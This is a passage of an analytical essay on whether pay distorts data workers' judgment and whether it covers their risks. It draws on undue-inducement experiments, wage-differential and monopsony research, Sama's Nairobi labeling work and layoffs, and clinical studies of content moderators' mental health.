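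Patients may also be a poor guide to how data workers respond to pay. Data workers are more like healthy volunteers, who also have no treatment to gain. Al and colleagues point out that healthy volunteers, who join trials mainly for the money, already come mostly from poorer groups, and that nobody has shown that higher payments would change this.

### Eating insects for money

Payment could influence what people try to find out without changing their sense of risk. Ambuehl (2024), in *An experimental test of whether financial incentives constitute undue inducement in decision-making*, tested this by offering 671 American students either $3 or $30 to eat whole insects, including mealworms and mole crickets. Every student knew both amounts and knew they were assigned at random, so nobody could take the higher sum as a hint that the insects were worse.

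Before deciding, most of the students chose between a video giving reasons to eat insects and one giving reasons not to. At $3, 81.2 percent chose the encouraging video, and at $30, 88.7 percent did. Among these students, the higher payment raised the share willing to eat the insects from 38 to 71 percent. In a comparison group that could not watch any videos, the share rose from 36 to 59 percent. The biased choice of videos therefore seems to have affected decisions, although the difference between the two increases could be due to chance (p = 0.105).

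Ambuehl then checked whether the students had made mistakes. After they decided, he gave them the insects to look at, touch and smell, and they stated the lowest payment they would now accept. A student who had agreed to $30 but now wanted $45 had made a $15 mistake. About a fifth of choices were mistakes at $3, compared with just under a tenth at $30.

Some people would care more about the students who lost than about those who gained. Ambuehl allowed for this by giving losses a weight α, between 0 and 1, and gains a weight of 1 − α. An offer is then acceptable if:

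(1 − α) × total gains ≥ α × total losses

A cap on payment makes sense only if some value of α makes the low offer acceptable and the high offer unacceptable, and no value did. The $3 offer was acceptable only if α was below about 0.18, whereas the $30 offer was acceptable up to about 0.92. These limits imply that the students' losses were more than four times their gains at $3, while their gains were about eleven times their losses at $30. Someone who wanted to protect the students could therefore justify banning both offers or only the $3 offer, but not only the $30 offer.

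The higher payment might also have influenced the prices students stated afterwards, so Ambuehl repeated the calculation with prices from students who had a $3 offer and no video. By that measure, the higher payment increased losses as well as gains, but there was still no case for a cap.

His second experiment involved 58 students in Germany, with another 348 in extended versions. Each student decided whether to take a 50 percent risk of losing €100 in exchange for a payment of €20 to €80. Before deciding, they chose one of two computerized advisors. The "Bold Advisor" recommended accepting every time the student would lose nothing, and half the time when the student would lose the €100. The "Cautious Advisor" recommended refusing every time the student would lose the €100, and half the time when the student would lose nothing. Students chose the Bold Advisor 29.7 percent of the time at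 payments of €30 or less and 47.4 percent of the time at €70 or more.

This looks like wishful thinking, but a perfectly rational person might do the same. Suppose someone cares only about her average winnings, follows the advice and keeps the payment *m* even if she loses the €100. Her average winnings are:

Bold Advisor: 0.5*m* + 0.25(*m* − 100) = 0.75*m* − 25

Cautious Advisor: 0.25*m*

At €20 she would lose €10 on average with the Bold Advisor and gain €5 with the Cautious one. At €80 she would gain €35 on average with the Bold Advisor and €20 with the Cautious one. She should switch to the Bold Advisor once the payment exceeds €50, because wrongly refusing then costs her more than wrongly accepting. A student who could earn $30 for eating insects had a similar reason to look for encouragement.

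At the higher payments, though, the students overestimated their chance of avoiding a loss, putting it at 56.6 percent on average when it should have been 50. They also made slightly more mistakes, but their gains grew so much that Ambuehl again found no case for a cap. In one of the two main versions, the evidence for this was only suggestive (p = 0.084). The result also held when any loss came three months after the payment, which matters for data work because psychological harm may appear long after workers are paid.

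### High pay as a warning

Ambuehl's students knew that chance had set their pay, but someone who sees an advertisement may wonder why the job pays so well. In *Informative inducement* (2010), Cryder, London and colleagues ran three experiments on how Americans judged studies that offered different payments. Higher pay made people more willing to take part, but it also made them think the studies were riskier and spend longer looking at information about the risks. George Loewenstein, one of the researchers, warned in a Washington University in St. Louis press release, *Human guinea pigs link pay and risk levels*, that people also assume a study that pays little is safe.

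*Pill or bill?* (Hoffart and Scheibehenne, 2019) found weaker evidence that higher pay leads people to perceive more risk. The researchers asked 483 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online platform for small paid tasks, to read about an imaginary trial of an Ebola vaccine and estimate how many of 1,000 women would suffer side effects. People who read that the trial paid $500 expected 170 on average, while those who read that it paid $10,000 expected 237. These averages exclude the most extreme fifth of the answers, as the researchers had planned in advance. With those answers included, the evidence for an effect disappeared. Many people had answered 0 or 1,000, and the researchers suspect they were not taking the task seriously. An earlier experiment with pharmacy students, *The influence of risk and monetary payment on the research participation decision* (2004), found no link between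 pay and perceived risk.

Halpern and colleagues found no such link either, and their patients were making real decisions. They may have found none because the consent forms described the risks. Hoffart and Scheibehenne cite research in which people who were not told the probabilities guessed them from the size of the reward. If that explanation is right, pay would matter most as a clue to risk where the risks are poorly described.

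Applicants could take a higher wage for violent text as a warning, as long as more harmful tasks pay more. Sama's basic wage was close to the minimum for a receptionist, which would have given applicants little reason to expect descriptions of torture. Extra pay also doesn't always make people careful. A task designer in *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) thought that workers ignored a content warning because they knew such tasks paid more.

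### What the experiments imply for data work

These results weaken the case for keeping data workers' wages low to protect their judgment. Even Al and colleagues accept that large payments do not seem to distort how people see risks. The finding that payment did not make patients feel more coerced is also some evidence against Al and colleagues' worry about irresistible offers, at least for sums up to $500.

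In the medical trials, however, an ethics committee had reviewed the risks, as Emanuel's defense of payment requires, and the consent forms described them. Data workers may have neither protection. Many of the task designers in *Locating Risk* (2025) saw warning workers about harmful material as a tradeoff with data quality. Even an honest description can leave a lot out. Ambuehl's students had read brief descriptions of the insects, but handling them changed the price they wanted by an average of $6.68, up or down.

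A patient decides once whether to join a trial, whereas a labeler returns to the material every day, and her reaction to it may change. Refusing also has different financial consequences. Ambuehl's students received $35 for completing the session even if they ate nothing. Academe Blog's *Academia and the Ethics of Crowdsourced Research* (2021) reports that a small group of workers completes most of the tasks on crowdwork platforms, and that many people rely on the income for rent, food and healthcare.

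Someone in that position can make a careful decision and still be unable to refuse. Ambuehl's method would record a gain of 20 cents an hour for Grace, the hypothetical labeler, even though she would turn the job down if cleaning covered her bills. It takes her alternatives as given, so it can detect a mistaken choice but not a constrained one. Ambuehl writes that questions of autonomy and consent need research beyond his measure of welfare.

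### Experiments on real labeling jobs

*Testing the Compensating Wage Theory Using Online Labor Market Experiments*, a preliminary draft by Pörtner, Toomim and Hassairi (2014), describes the experiment closest to real data work. The researchers posted an image-labeling job on Mechanical Turk, and 3,036 workers in the United States looked at it. The pictures came in sets of five, and the researchers randomly varied how many were disturbing, from none to all five. The disturbing pictures included amputations, autopsies and war atrocities. Pay varied from 5 to 50 cents a set.

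Workers were about 9 percentage points less likely to accept the job if all the pictures were disturbing than if none were, and those who accepted completed about four fewer sets. By the draft's estimates, pay would have to rise roughly fivefold to bring acceptance back up, for example from 10 cents to 47. *Only If You Pay Me More* (Toomim, Hassairi and Pörtner, 2015), the public version of the draft, also concludes that workers need substantially more money to accept worse conditions.

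The experiment shows that money can persuade people to label gruesome pictures, but it does not show whether money impairs their judgment. The researchers did not vary what workers learned about psychological risks, and the draft reports no measure of distress or regret. The workers did not know they were in an experiment, although university ethics boards had approved it.

No experiment seems to have varied both pay and risk disclosure in real labeling work. Such an experiment could show whether higher pay makes workers respond less to a clear warning, which would be evidence of undue inducement. The researchers would also have to offer some workers harmless labeling at a similar wage. If many workers who already understood the risk switched, the lack of other work had probably kept them in the harmful job.

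Researchers would also need to vary the amount of harmful material and the cost of leaving. Ambuehl's students lost the promised payment and another $20 if they agreed to eat an insect and then backed out, and only five backed out. A similar penalty in a labeling experiment could make regret look rarer than it is. Some workers in *Worker Discretion Advised* wanted at least partial payment when they left a task because of its content. Researchers could offer this to a random group and see how many more left. They would have to follow all participants for months, because regret and symptoms may develop slowly.

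It would be wrong to expose people to harmful material just to see whether they regretted it. But a vendor that already assigns such work could let researchers add warnings, harmless alternatives or paid exits for randomly chosen workers, while the others kept their usual terms.

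## Labor-market evidence on alternatives and pay for risk

Economists' standard explanation for why people knowingly take harmful jobs is that those jobs pay more than safe ones. They call the extra pay a compensating wage differential. If the theory described data work well, a moderator's wage would include extra pay for the risk to her mental health, and by taking the job she would show that she considered it enough. This requires that she know the risk and that employers compete for her.

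### The price of a known risk

Suppose a worker can choose between a safe job and a risky one that is otherwise the same. Let *p* be the chance that the risky job harms her in a given year, and *L* the cost of that harm to her in dollars, including whatever she would pay to avoid the suffering. If she knows both, she takes the risky job only if:

risky wage ≥ safe wage + *p* × *L*

With *L* at $3,000 a year and *p* at 0.10, she needs at least $300 a year in extra pay, and more if she dislikes risking her health. If counseling halved the risk, she would accept an extra $150 a year, so the employer would have a financial reason to provide it at any annual cost below $150 per worker.

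If the recruiter tells her that *p* is 0.02, she accepts $60 for a risk that should cost the employer $300. The employer also loses most of its reason to provide counseling, because halving the risk she perceives would save only $30 in wages. An honest warning would correct both the underpayment and the weak incentive to provide counseling.

Poverty also lowers the premium, but a warning does nothing about it. An extra dollar usually matters more to someone who has few of them, and economists often express this by measuring well-being as the logarithm of income. If a worker earns *y* in a safe job and the harm would reduce her well-being by a fixed amount *D*, she accepts an extra payment *x* when:

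ln(*y* + *x*) − *pD* ≥ ln(*y*), or *x* ≥ *y*(e^(*pD*) − 1)

The lowest premium she will accept is therefore a fixed percentage of her safe income. If a worker with a $6,000 safe job wants $300, which is 5 percent, then a worker with a $1,500 safe job wants only $75. Both understand the risk perfectly and would suffer equally. The poorer worker simply has more urgent uses for the money. (Grace's premium of 60 cents an hour, which stayed the same whatever cleaning paid, was a simplification.)

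Often no safe job is available. Suppose the safe job pays $2,000 a year but has no vacancies, and the worker gets by on $1,200 from odd jobs. If she requires an extra $300 to accept the risk, she will take the risky job for $1,500, and anyone who compared that wage with the safe job's $2,000 would conclude that danger lowers pay.

In the Nairobi project, the closest thing to a compensating differential (extra pay for a job's risks) was Sama's $70 monthly bonus for explicit text, or $840 a year. If one labeler in ten became ill each year, the bonus would cover the expected cost of illness for anyone who put the cost of becoming ill below $8,400, nearly three years of a labeler's total pay. If half became ill each year, it would be enough only for those who put that cost below $1,680. The labelers said nobody had properly warned them, so they could not have made this calculation.

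### Measuring pay for danger

Economists usually estimate how much extra workers are paid for danger by comparing wages across jobs with different death rates, controlling for education, industry and other differences. If each worker earns $900 more a year in jobs with one more annual death per 10,000 workers, then 10,000 workers together receive $9 million for one expected death. Regulators use such figures to decide how much a safety rule is worth. The US Department of Transportation used $9.6 million per death prevented in 2015.

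*Non-Wage Amenities* (Mas 2025), a review of research on working conditions, concludes that the method has generally failed to produce reliable estimates. A report for the US Environmental Protection Agency used three datasets and many versions of the calculation. Small changes altered the results substantially, and many results implied that workers accept lower pay for more dangerous work. Published estimates agree more closely, but Mas attributes much of that agreement to researchers, journals and regulators discarding results that seem unreasonable.

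The best recent attempt is Lavetti and Schmutte (2018), in *Estimating Compensating Wage Differentials with Endogenous Job Mobility*, which uses records of all formal jobs in Brazil from 2003 to 2010. Mas reports how the estimate changed as they held more things constant:

| What the comparison holds constant | Pay difference for one more death per 1,000 workers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 16% lower |
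| Education, occupation, industry, experience and race | 32% higher |
| The individual worker as well | 4% higher |
| The employer and the match between worker and job as well | 19% higher |

Lavetti and Schmutte prefer the last figure. The estimates probably vary so much because the worst jobs tend to be dangerous, unpleasant and badly paid. A worker who moves to a better employer gains both pay and safety, which hides any extra pay the first employer offered for the danger. Mas finds the same pattern across most of this research, with more productive firms offering both higher wages and better conditions.

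Workers may still care about bad conditions. When Germany banned smoking indoors, daily earnings in small part-time jobs at bars and restaurants fell by 2.5 percent, as the theory predicts when a job becomes more pleasant. But Lavetti's *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets* (2023) describes the credibility problems of such estimates as persistent, even after decades of better data and methods.

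Pay for risk would be harder to study in data work than in mining or construction. Governments count deaths at work fairly well, but a moderator's trauma may appear after she has left the job and never be recorded. Estimates of pay for risk also assume that workers know the risk. If a study found no extra pay for work with violent content, the workers might not have known the risk, might have lacked alternatives or might not have minded the material, and wage data alone could not show which.

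### Employers' power over pay

The theory of compensating differentials assumes that an underpaid worker can move to a competitor. An employer with monopsony power can pay less because workers cannot easily leave. How much less depends on *e*, the elasticity of labor supply to that one employer, which is the percentage by which its workforce grows when it raises pay by 1 percent.

The formula comes from weighing the cost of a small raise against its benefit. Raising pay by 1 percent costs the employer 1 percent of the wage for each worker it already has. It also brings in *e* percent more workers, each of whom earns the employer the difference between her marginal product (MP, the revenue she adds) and her wage. Profit is highest when the two sides are equal:

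wage = *e* × (MP − wage), which gives wage = MP × *e*/(1 + *e*)

A worker who adds $10 an hour would earn $9.09 if *e* were 10, $5.00 if it were 1, and 91 cents if it were 0.1.

Dube, Jacobs and colleagues estimated *e* for Amazon Mechanical Turk at around 0.1 in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (2018). They used records of more than 640,000 batches of tasks posted between January 2014 and August 2017. A machine-learning program used each batch's title, description, size and other features to predict how much it would pay and how long it would take to disappear from the site. The researchers then checked whether batches that paid more than predicted also filled faster than predicted. A batch that paid 10 percent more filled only about 0.8 percent faster.

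A task might pay well because it is tedious in a way that no program could detect, so Dube and colleagues also reanalyzed five experiments in which other researchers had varied pay at random. In one, 1,800 workers got a private offer of 3, 4 or 5 cents to judge whether a product review was positive. Of the 600 workers offered each price, 357 accepted at 3 cents, 351 at 4 and 371 at 5. In another, workers were asked to think of uses for a brick. Just over half agreed to do it for nothing, and offering 25 cents raised that to 69 percent. The average elasticity across the five experiments, weighted by precision, was 0.14.

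By the formula above, 0.14 implies that workers receive 12 percent of the value they produce. Dube and colleagues use a more detailed version, in which a requester (whoever posts the task) has to attract workers and then keep them, and estimate the share at "less than 20%". They suspect that workers differ widely in which tasks they like and have trouble finding better ones. Mechanical Turk did not let workers sort tasks by actual hourly earnings.

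These figures measure how much power requesters had, and the 20 percent holds only if requesters used all of it. University researchers, for example, may pay more than they need to out of principle. In two of the three experiments on attracting workers, the estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero. The tasks were also tiny, and a worker who would surely compare monthly salaries may not bother to compare 3 cents with 5. The data cover one platform and end in 2017, when Amazon blocked the researchers' software, so they predate the boom in chatbots.

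The low elasticity helps explain why Pörtner and colleagues found that pay for labeling gruesome pictures would have to rise about fivefold to bring acceptance back up. At an elasticity of 0.1, a fivefold raise increases acceptance by only about 17 percent. Their figure therefore reflects how little these workers respond to pay, as well as how much they dislike the pictures.

Nobody seems to have estimated *e* for a vendor in Nairobi. The Sama labelers took home about a ninth of what OpenAI paid for their time, but the fee also covered other costs, and the pay figures cannot show how much of the rest would have gone to the workers in a more competitive labor market.

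### Pay and dependence in recent data work

The best-paid data workers often handle the least disturbing material. Zach Robertson, a Stanford doctoral student in computer science, signed up to write hard reasoning questions for ChatGPT and was surprised to earn $100 an hour, according to Stanford HAI's *Exploring the Complex Ethical Challenges of Data Annotation* (2024). That is about 70 times what the Nairobi labelers took home for reading about torture. Robertson wanted to see what annotation was like and could presumably have stopped whenever he liked.

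The comparison doesn't refute the theory of compensating differentials, because the theory concerns people with the same skills in the same labor market. Few people can write such questions, and American wages are far higher than Kenyan ones. But the comparison fits the wider pattern that Mas describes. In the United States in 2014, benefits such as health insurance and paid leave made up more than twice as large a share of compensation for workers near the top of the pay scale as for those near the bottom. If pay and conditions improve together, wages are a poor guide to how dangerous a job is.

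Recent evidence from Kenya points to very low pay outside the larger vendors. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes a workforce that often earns a few dollars a day. By comparison, Sama's lowest salary in 2025 was about $11 per working day. Michael Geoffrey Asia, now secretary general of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, told Koebler that he spent eight hours a day labeling pornography, then started a second job sending people sexual messages while posing as different characters. The association is campaigning for higher pay, better benefits, better mental health care and an end to strict nondisclosure agreements. Koebler's pay figure is a journalist's summary, not a survey result, and the association's members may be more dissatisfied than other labelers.

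Pay per task also overstates what a crowdworker earns, because she isn't paid for the time she spends finding tasks and some requesters refuse to pay for finished work. Suppose she spends 20 minutes looking for tasks and an hour completing $6 worth of them, and a requester rejects a tenth of the work. She has earned $5.40 in 80 minutes, or $4.05 an hour. A worker who cannot predict either loss will have trouble telling whether a task with disturbing content pays more per hour.

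Robertson and three other students met members of Turkopticon, a nonprofit run by Mechanical Turk workers. Robertson came away with the impression that people whose main income is annotation often feel unable to choose another project, since the disturbing one may pay best. In such cases, the higher pay is a compensating differential and workers respond to it, but they may still not feel free to refuse the task.

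### Do these jobs pay more than local alternatives?

Defenders of outsourcing argue that low pay by American standards can be good pay in Nairobi, and that the workers would be worse off if the jobs disappeared. *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya* (Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft, 2021) reports a rare randomized trial of this claim. The researchers followed 1,115 young people from poor neighborhoods who had applied for a ten-day course at Sama. They randomly assigned 548 to take the course and be considered for a job by Sama, 286 to take the course without a referral, and 281 to receive neither.

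About two and a half years later, the group with referrals earned 37 percent more than the group that got neither, which averaged 13,440 shillings a month. Unemployment was 10 percentage points lower, at about 20 percent. The gain in earnings was 26 percent for men and 60 percent for women. Only half the people with referrals ever worked at Sama, so the gain for those who did was probably about twice as large. They also rated their lives half a point higher on a scale from 0 to 10.

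This is strong evidence, from a comparison group that Sama could not choose, that the jobs made people better off. The gain is much smaller than the company once claimed. Vota (2026), in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*, recalls that Sama told a 2017 meeting that its workers' incomes quadrupled after four years. An audit the year before had found that only 32 percent of the former workers it sampled had answered the company's follow-up survey.

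Much of the earnings gain came from working longer hours. The group with referrals worked 22 percent more hours a week, so its earnings per hour were only about 12 percent higher. Extra hours are themselves a benefit to someone with too little work. Still, the main advantage of a Sama job seems to have been steady, full-time work, which a worker loses if she quits.

Atkin and colleagues call Sama's pay generous, at about 2.5 times Kenya's formal minimum wage, but Perrigo found that the OpenAI labelers earned less per hour than the minimum for a Nairobi receptionist. The two comparisons use different minimums, and Atkin and colleagues include benefits while Perrigo uses pay after tax. For a typical month at Sama, with 22 nine-hour shifts, the receptionist's minimum comes to about $300. This nearly equals the average package of $301 that Atkin and colleagues report, although the figures are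 from slightly different years.

A better test for the OpenAI project is to compare the labelers' pay with what similar people earned elsewhere. If the unemployed members of the comparison group earned nothing, those with work averaged about 19,200 shillings a month. A year or two later, the junior labelers' basic salary was 21,000 shillings a month, which is hardly more after inflation. A bonus for reading explicit text raised their pay to nearly 30,000. On this rough comparison, the bonus accounted for most of the job's pay advantage, so the labelers could not have given up the harmful part of the work and kept that advantage.

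The trial cannot show whether the bonus was enough. Atkin and colleagues describe jobs such as tagging images and classifying data for Google and Walmart, and such work can improve someone's life without exposing her to anything violent. A good wage by local standards also does not rule out monopsony power. An employer can pay more than every other employer in the city and still keep most of the value its workers produce if their next best option is bad enough.

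The reply also has the awkward consequence that the more a job pays compared with the alternatives, the more a worker loses by leaving it.

### When the client leaves

On April 16, 2026, after losing its Meta contract, Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 employees in Nairobi, most of whom worked on the canceled program. In a statement quoted in Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026), the company said it had tried to keep the work and was supporting the affected staff "with care and respect". Annepeace Alwala, who led Sama in Kenya, said changes in client programs were standard in the industry.

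Sama had already ended its OpenAI project and, in January 2023, cut about 200 jobs when it stopped moderating content. Because it had given up both, the people who lost their jobs in April 2026 were not doing the work that critics had most wanted to end. Workers who choose a harmless labeling job may still have no control over how long it lasts.

The formula for compensating differentials also applies to job insecurity. If a worker judges from the scale of the April cuts that she has a one-in-three chance of losing her job in a given year, and she would then be out of work for three months, her expected loss is one month's pay. A fully informed worker would therefore want about 8 percent more than a secure job pays, before any allowance for disturbing content.

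The dismissed workers' losses depend on who else will hire them. In the trial, people who had left Sama before the final survey were still earning well above the comparison group, which suggests that other employers valued the experience. But these people had not left at random, and they left one at a time while Sama was hiring for a large contract. Vota points out that nobody has measured what happens when more than a thousand people with the same skills start looking for work in the same month. The dismissed workers also started looking at a bad time. Ndege (2026) reports in *Kenyan companies cut jobs after 15-month hiring streak* that Kenyan businesses reduced employment in May 2026 for the first time in 15 months.

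Applicants who took Sama's course without a referral did not earn statistically significantly more after two and a half years than people who had not taken it. Many seem to have waited for digital work and then settled for jobs in other industries. This suggests that few other companies in Nairobi were hiring for those skills, and employers have the most power over pay when workers have few other places to go.

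An employer's dependence on a client can also affect what workers dare to ask for. Daniel Motaung tried to organize a union among Sama's Facebook moderators in 2019. Vota cites a TIME report that his dismissal letter accused him of putting the company's relationship with Facebook at great risk. Sama says it fired him for bullying and coercing colleagues. Whichever account is right, a moderator who read the letter would have learned that her employer could lose its client over a complaint, and that she and her colleagues could lose their jobs.

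With Sama in liquidation, as Perrigo reported, a former labeler whose symptoms appear only now may have no employer left to ask for counseling.

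## Clinical studies of harm to content moderators

To judge whether a bonus covers the risk of a job, a worker has to know *p*, the chance that the job will harm her in a given year. Grace's recruiter could tell her it was one in ten, but a real recruiter could not give a figure because nobody has measured *p* for moderators or labelers. Psychologists have measured the share of moderators who have symptoms at a particular time, which is easier. That share includes people who were ill before they took the job and misses people who became ill and left.

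### What the questionnaires measure

Most of the studies use short questionnaires. People taking the CORE-10, a British measure of psychological distress, rate ten statements about the past week from 0 to 4. The statements cover anxiety, depression, trauma, physical problems, daily functioning and risk of self-harm. A total of 10 or less is non-clinical, 13 or more is typical of people with depression, and 25 or more is severe. The PHQ-9 covers nine symptoms of depression over two weeks, with a cutoff of 10 out of 27.

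Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) involves unwanted memories, avoidance of reminders, negative emotions such as guilt, and constant alertness. The PDS-5 questionnaire measures these symptoms, with a cutoff of 27.5. A diagnosis also requires a qualifying traumatic experience. Under the American Psychiatric Association's manual, the DSM-5, seeing trauma on a screen qualifies only if it is part of someone's work and the exposure is repeated or extreme, as it can be for a moderator who reviews videos of beheadings.

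Secondary traumatic stress produces similar symptoms through exposure to other people's suffering. Researchers usually measure it with the 17-item Secondary Traumatic Stress Scale, which was designed for therapists with traumatized clients. Gonzalez and Matias (2025) point out in *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* that the scale assumes workers can choose their cases, which many moderators cannot. Burnout, a state of exhaustion, cynicism and a reduced sense of accomplishment, is measured with the Maslach Burnout Inventory. Psychologists developed it to study stress in organizations, and a high score does not indicate a medical condition.

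Even a clinical questionnaire only identifies people whom a professional should examine. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 moderators have PTSD, and that a questionnaire flags 80 percent of them and 20 percent of everyone else. It will flag 40 people with PTSD, miss the other ten, and flag 190 people who don't have it. A journalist could then report that 23 percent of moderators scored in the PTSD range, although only about one in six of those people had PTSD.

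Researchers have also tested few of these scales in the places where moderators work. Gonzalez and Matias found validation studies of the Secondary Traumatic Stress Scale in only three languages and five countries. Proper diagnosis is hard to get in some of these places. Kenya, for example, has 0.2 mental health professionals per 100,000 people, according to figures they cite.

### Two surveys of distress

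Spence and colleagues (2024) ran one of the first large surveys of content moderators, reported in *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*. They advertised the survey through professional networks and social media and asked moderators to pass it on to colleagues. Of the 213 people who started, 167 finished. Most lived in Europe, and only four in Africa.

The earlier survey's response rate was unknown, and the most distressed moderators may have been the most likely to answer. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, therefore repeated the survey at a single international company in the entertainment industry. Of its about 200 moderators, 160 replied, mostly from Asia and North America.

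| | Open online survey | Single company |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy range on the CORE-10 | 6.9% | 24.4% |
| Moderate to severe distress | 34.6% | 24.4% |
| Score of 13 or more, typical of depression | 47.6% | 33.8% |
| Low wellbeing on a separate scale | 27.4% | 28.8% |
| Sees distressing material daily | 40.8% | 28.7% |

Spence and DeMarco say they mostly replicated the earlier findings, and their abstract rounds 24.4 percent up to "over a quarter". But distress was clearly lower at the company than in the first survey. This may be because the first survey had volunteer bias or because the company's moderators saw distressing material less often. Their distress was still high by ordinary standards. Their average CORE-10 score was 10.7, compared with 4.7 in a general-population sample that Spence and DeMarco cite. In a British survey of students, 17.2 percent had moderate to severe distress.

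In both surveys, moderators who saw distressing material every day reported more psychological distress than those who rarely or never saw it. In the first, they scored 3.35 points higher on the CORE-10 than moderators who saw it less than monthly, after adjustment for age, sex, location and time in the job. At the company, the gap was 4.68 points, and the daily group also scored about nine points higher on a trauma scale that runs from 17 to 85. Researchers call this pattern a dose–response relationship, meaning that more exposure goes with more harm. The company's results look more like a threshold at daily exposure, because moderators who saw such material weekly or monthly scored almost the same as those who seldom or never did.

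When Spence and colleagues also adjusted for supportive colleagues, feedback about the value of the work and guilt about taking breaks, the gap in the first survey shrank from 3.35 points to 1.07 and was no longer statistically significant, though the confidence interval extended to 3.55 points. They conclude that good working conditions help protect moderators from the material. This is plausible, but the analysis doesn't establish it, because they did not test whether exposure did less harm to moderators with supportive colleagues. They also acknowledge that guilt about breaks may be a symptom of distress, and adjusting for a symptom can hide part of the harm.

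Spence and DeMarco added a standard coping questionnaire to the company survey. Moderators who used problem-focused coping, or acting on the source of the stress, had less distress and fewer trauma symptoms. Those who relied on avoidant coping, such as denial or alcohol, had more of both. For emotion-focused coping, such as looking for sympathy, the paper reports the association in both directions. Spence and DeMarco recommend training in problem-focused coping. However, severe distress may lead people to drink or stop trying to solve problems. Acting on the source of the stress is also easier for moderators who can change queues without losing pay.

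However, half of the 89 moderators who had moved from the company's customer support team said that their wellbeing had improved. Answering angry customers is also stressful, so for some people moderation was a better job than their previous one.

### Questionnaires compared with diagnostic interviews

Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, surveyed 166 moderators who worked for contractors of a large technology company, mainly in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. On average, they spent three hours a day on potentially distressing material and had 13 unwanted memories of it in two weeks. On questionnaires, 48.5 percent scored above the cutoff for depression and 25.9 percent above the cutoff for PTSD. The paper also gives a PTSD figure of 47.8 percent, which counts the same 43 people out of the 90 who reported a qualifying trauma.

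The same researchers then interviewed 19 moderators in the Seattle area, along with 26 data labelers and technical support workers whose jobs did not normally involve disturbing content. Trained interviewers made the diagnoses under the supervision of licensed psychologists. Five of the 19 moderators (26.3 percent) scored above the PTSD cutoff on the questionnaire, but the interviewers diagnosed only one with current PTSD. They found that two had experienced PTSD at some point in their lives.

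The interviews gave stronger evidence of depression and related disorders. Three of the 19 moderators had a current mood disorder, compared with none of the 26 other workers, and 11 moderators had a history of major depression, compared with 7 of the other workers. But some moderators may have been depressed before they took the job, and the difference in current mood disorders had disappeared three months later.

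The comparison group also shows why the general population is a poor baseline. Nearly a third of those workers, who did no moderation, scored above the cutoff for depression, and the group had more alcohol problems than the moderators. The two groups did not differ significantly on the PTSD questionnaire. Interviewers rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms as much more severe, but they scored those symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma. All the moderators qualified because of their work, and only one of the comparison workers did, so the rule accounts for part of the gap.

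One diagnosis among only 19 moderators is compatible with a true rate from about 0.1 to 26 percent. If that rate were a valid estimate of *p*, and illness cost a worker $3,000, the fair premium would be between $4 and $780 a year.

Gauthier and colleagues did not find that longer daily exposure predicted worse symptoms, which seems to contradict Spence's surveys. However, few of the moderators spent more than about four hours a day on distressing material, probably because employers limited it, and this narrow range makes an effect of longer exposure harder to detect. Gauthier and colleagues expect a stronger relationship at longer hours and cite a 2021 meta-analysis that links greater exposure to trauma at work with a higher likelihood of PTSD.

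Negative thoughts, such as "I am a failure", were the best predictor of symptoms, both at the time and three months later. This finding is partly circular because such thoughts are also symptoms of depression. A poorer workplace culture was associated with more depression in both groups. Microsoft funded the research but, according to the paper, had no role in its design or analysis.

More than half the Seattle moderators earned at least $90,000 a year, while nearly four in five of the international group earned $30,000 or less. Almost the same share of each group scored above the PTSD cutoff. Nineteen people are too few to show that the risk is equal, but the result is no evidence that good pay protects moderators from the material.

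### A patient in Barcelona and litigants in Nairobi

*Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a 35-year-old patient at a Barcelona hospital who had no psychiatric history and had spent five years moderating content that included sexual assault and pedophilia. For a year she had had daily panic attacks, nightmares and intrusive images of what she had seen. She feared intensely for her son's safety and avoided contact with him. Her doctors diagnosed PTSD and treated her with psychotherapy and the antidepressant sertraline, but most of her symptoms persisted.

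The moderator's case is good evidence that moderation can cause such illness, though a single case cannot show how common it is. Her symptoms began after years of exposure and closely matched the material, a link that a questionnaire total cannot show. The case also shows that treatment may not undo the harm, so access to a therapist after someone becomes ill does not replace a warning beforehand.

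The largest set of diagnoses comes from a lawsuit in Nairobi by 185 people who moderated Facebook content for Sama between 2019 and 2023. Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, examined the 144 claimants who volunteered. *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (Stockwell, 2024) reports that he classed 81 percent of them as having "severe" PTSD. *The human cost of keeping social media clean* (Odongo, 2026) describes the category as severe or extremely severe and reports that at least 40 claimants were misusing alcohol, drugs or medication. Four had developed a fear of clustered holes after seeing decomposing bodies. Kanyanya concluded that the moderation work was the main cause.

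Kanyanya examined the claimants about a year after they had stopped moderating and found many "still in a precarious emotional state", according to his affidavit as quoted in The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*. If the diagnoses are right, the illness can persist after the exposure ends. But the claimants had lost their jobs, which could have caused or prolonged some of the depression and anxiety he diagnosed alongside PTSD. Neither Stockwell nor Odongo names the tests he used, and he had no comparison group.

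The diagnoses cannot support a claim about all moderators, because the claimants had reasons to describe their symptoms fully and moderators who stayed well had less reason to sue. Foxglove, a British nonprofit that supports the case, says that everyone tested had been traumatized and that the work gives PTSD to "almost everyone". Eighty-one percent of the 144 people tested is about 117. If everyone else stayed healthy, that would be 45 percent of the 260 moderators whom Foxglove says Sama laid off in 2023. The true share could be lower, because the claimants may include people who left before then, and more than 260 people would have worked there over those four years.

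Moderation work in Nairobi may also have been more dangerous than at the companies in the surveys. Odongo reports that moderators worked under constant monitoring and had 70 seconds for each item, later cut to 50. The gap between 81 percent in Nairobi and 26 percent in the study by Gauthier and colleagues could come from heavier exposure, the selection of claimants or different methods of assessment, and nobody can separate the effects of the three.

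### Why nobody can state the risk

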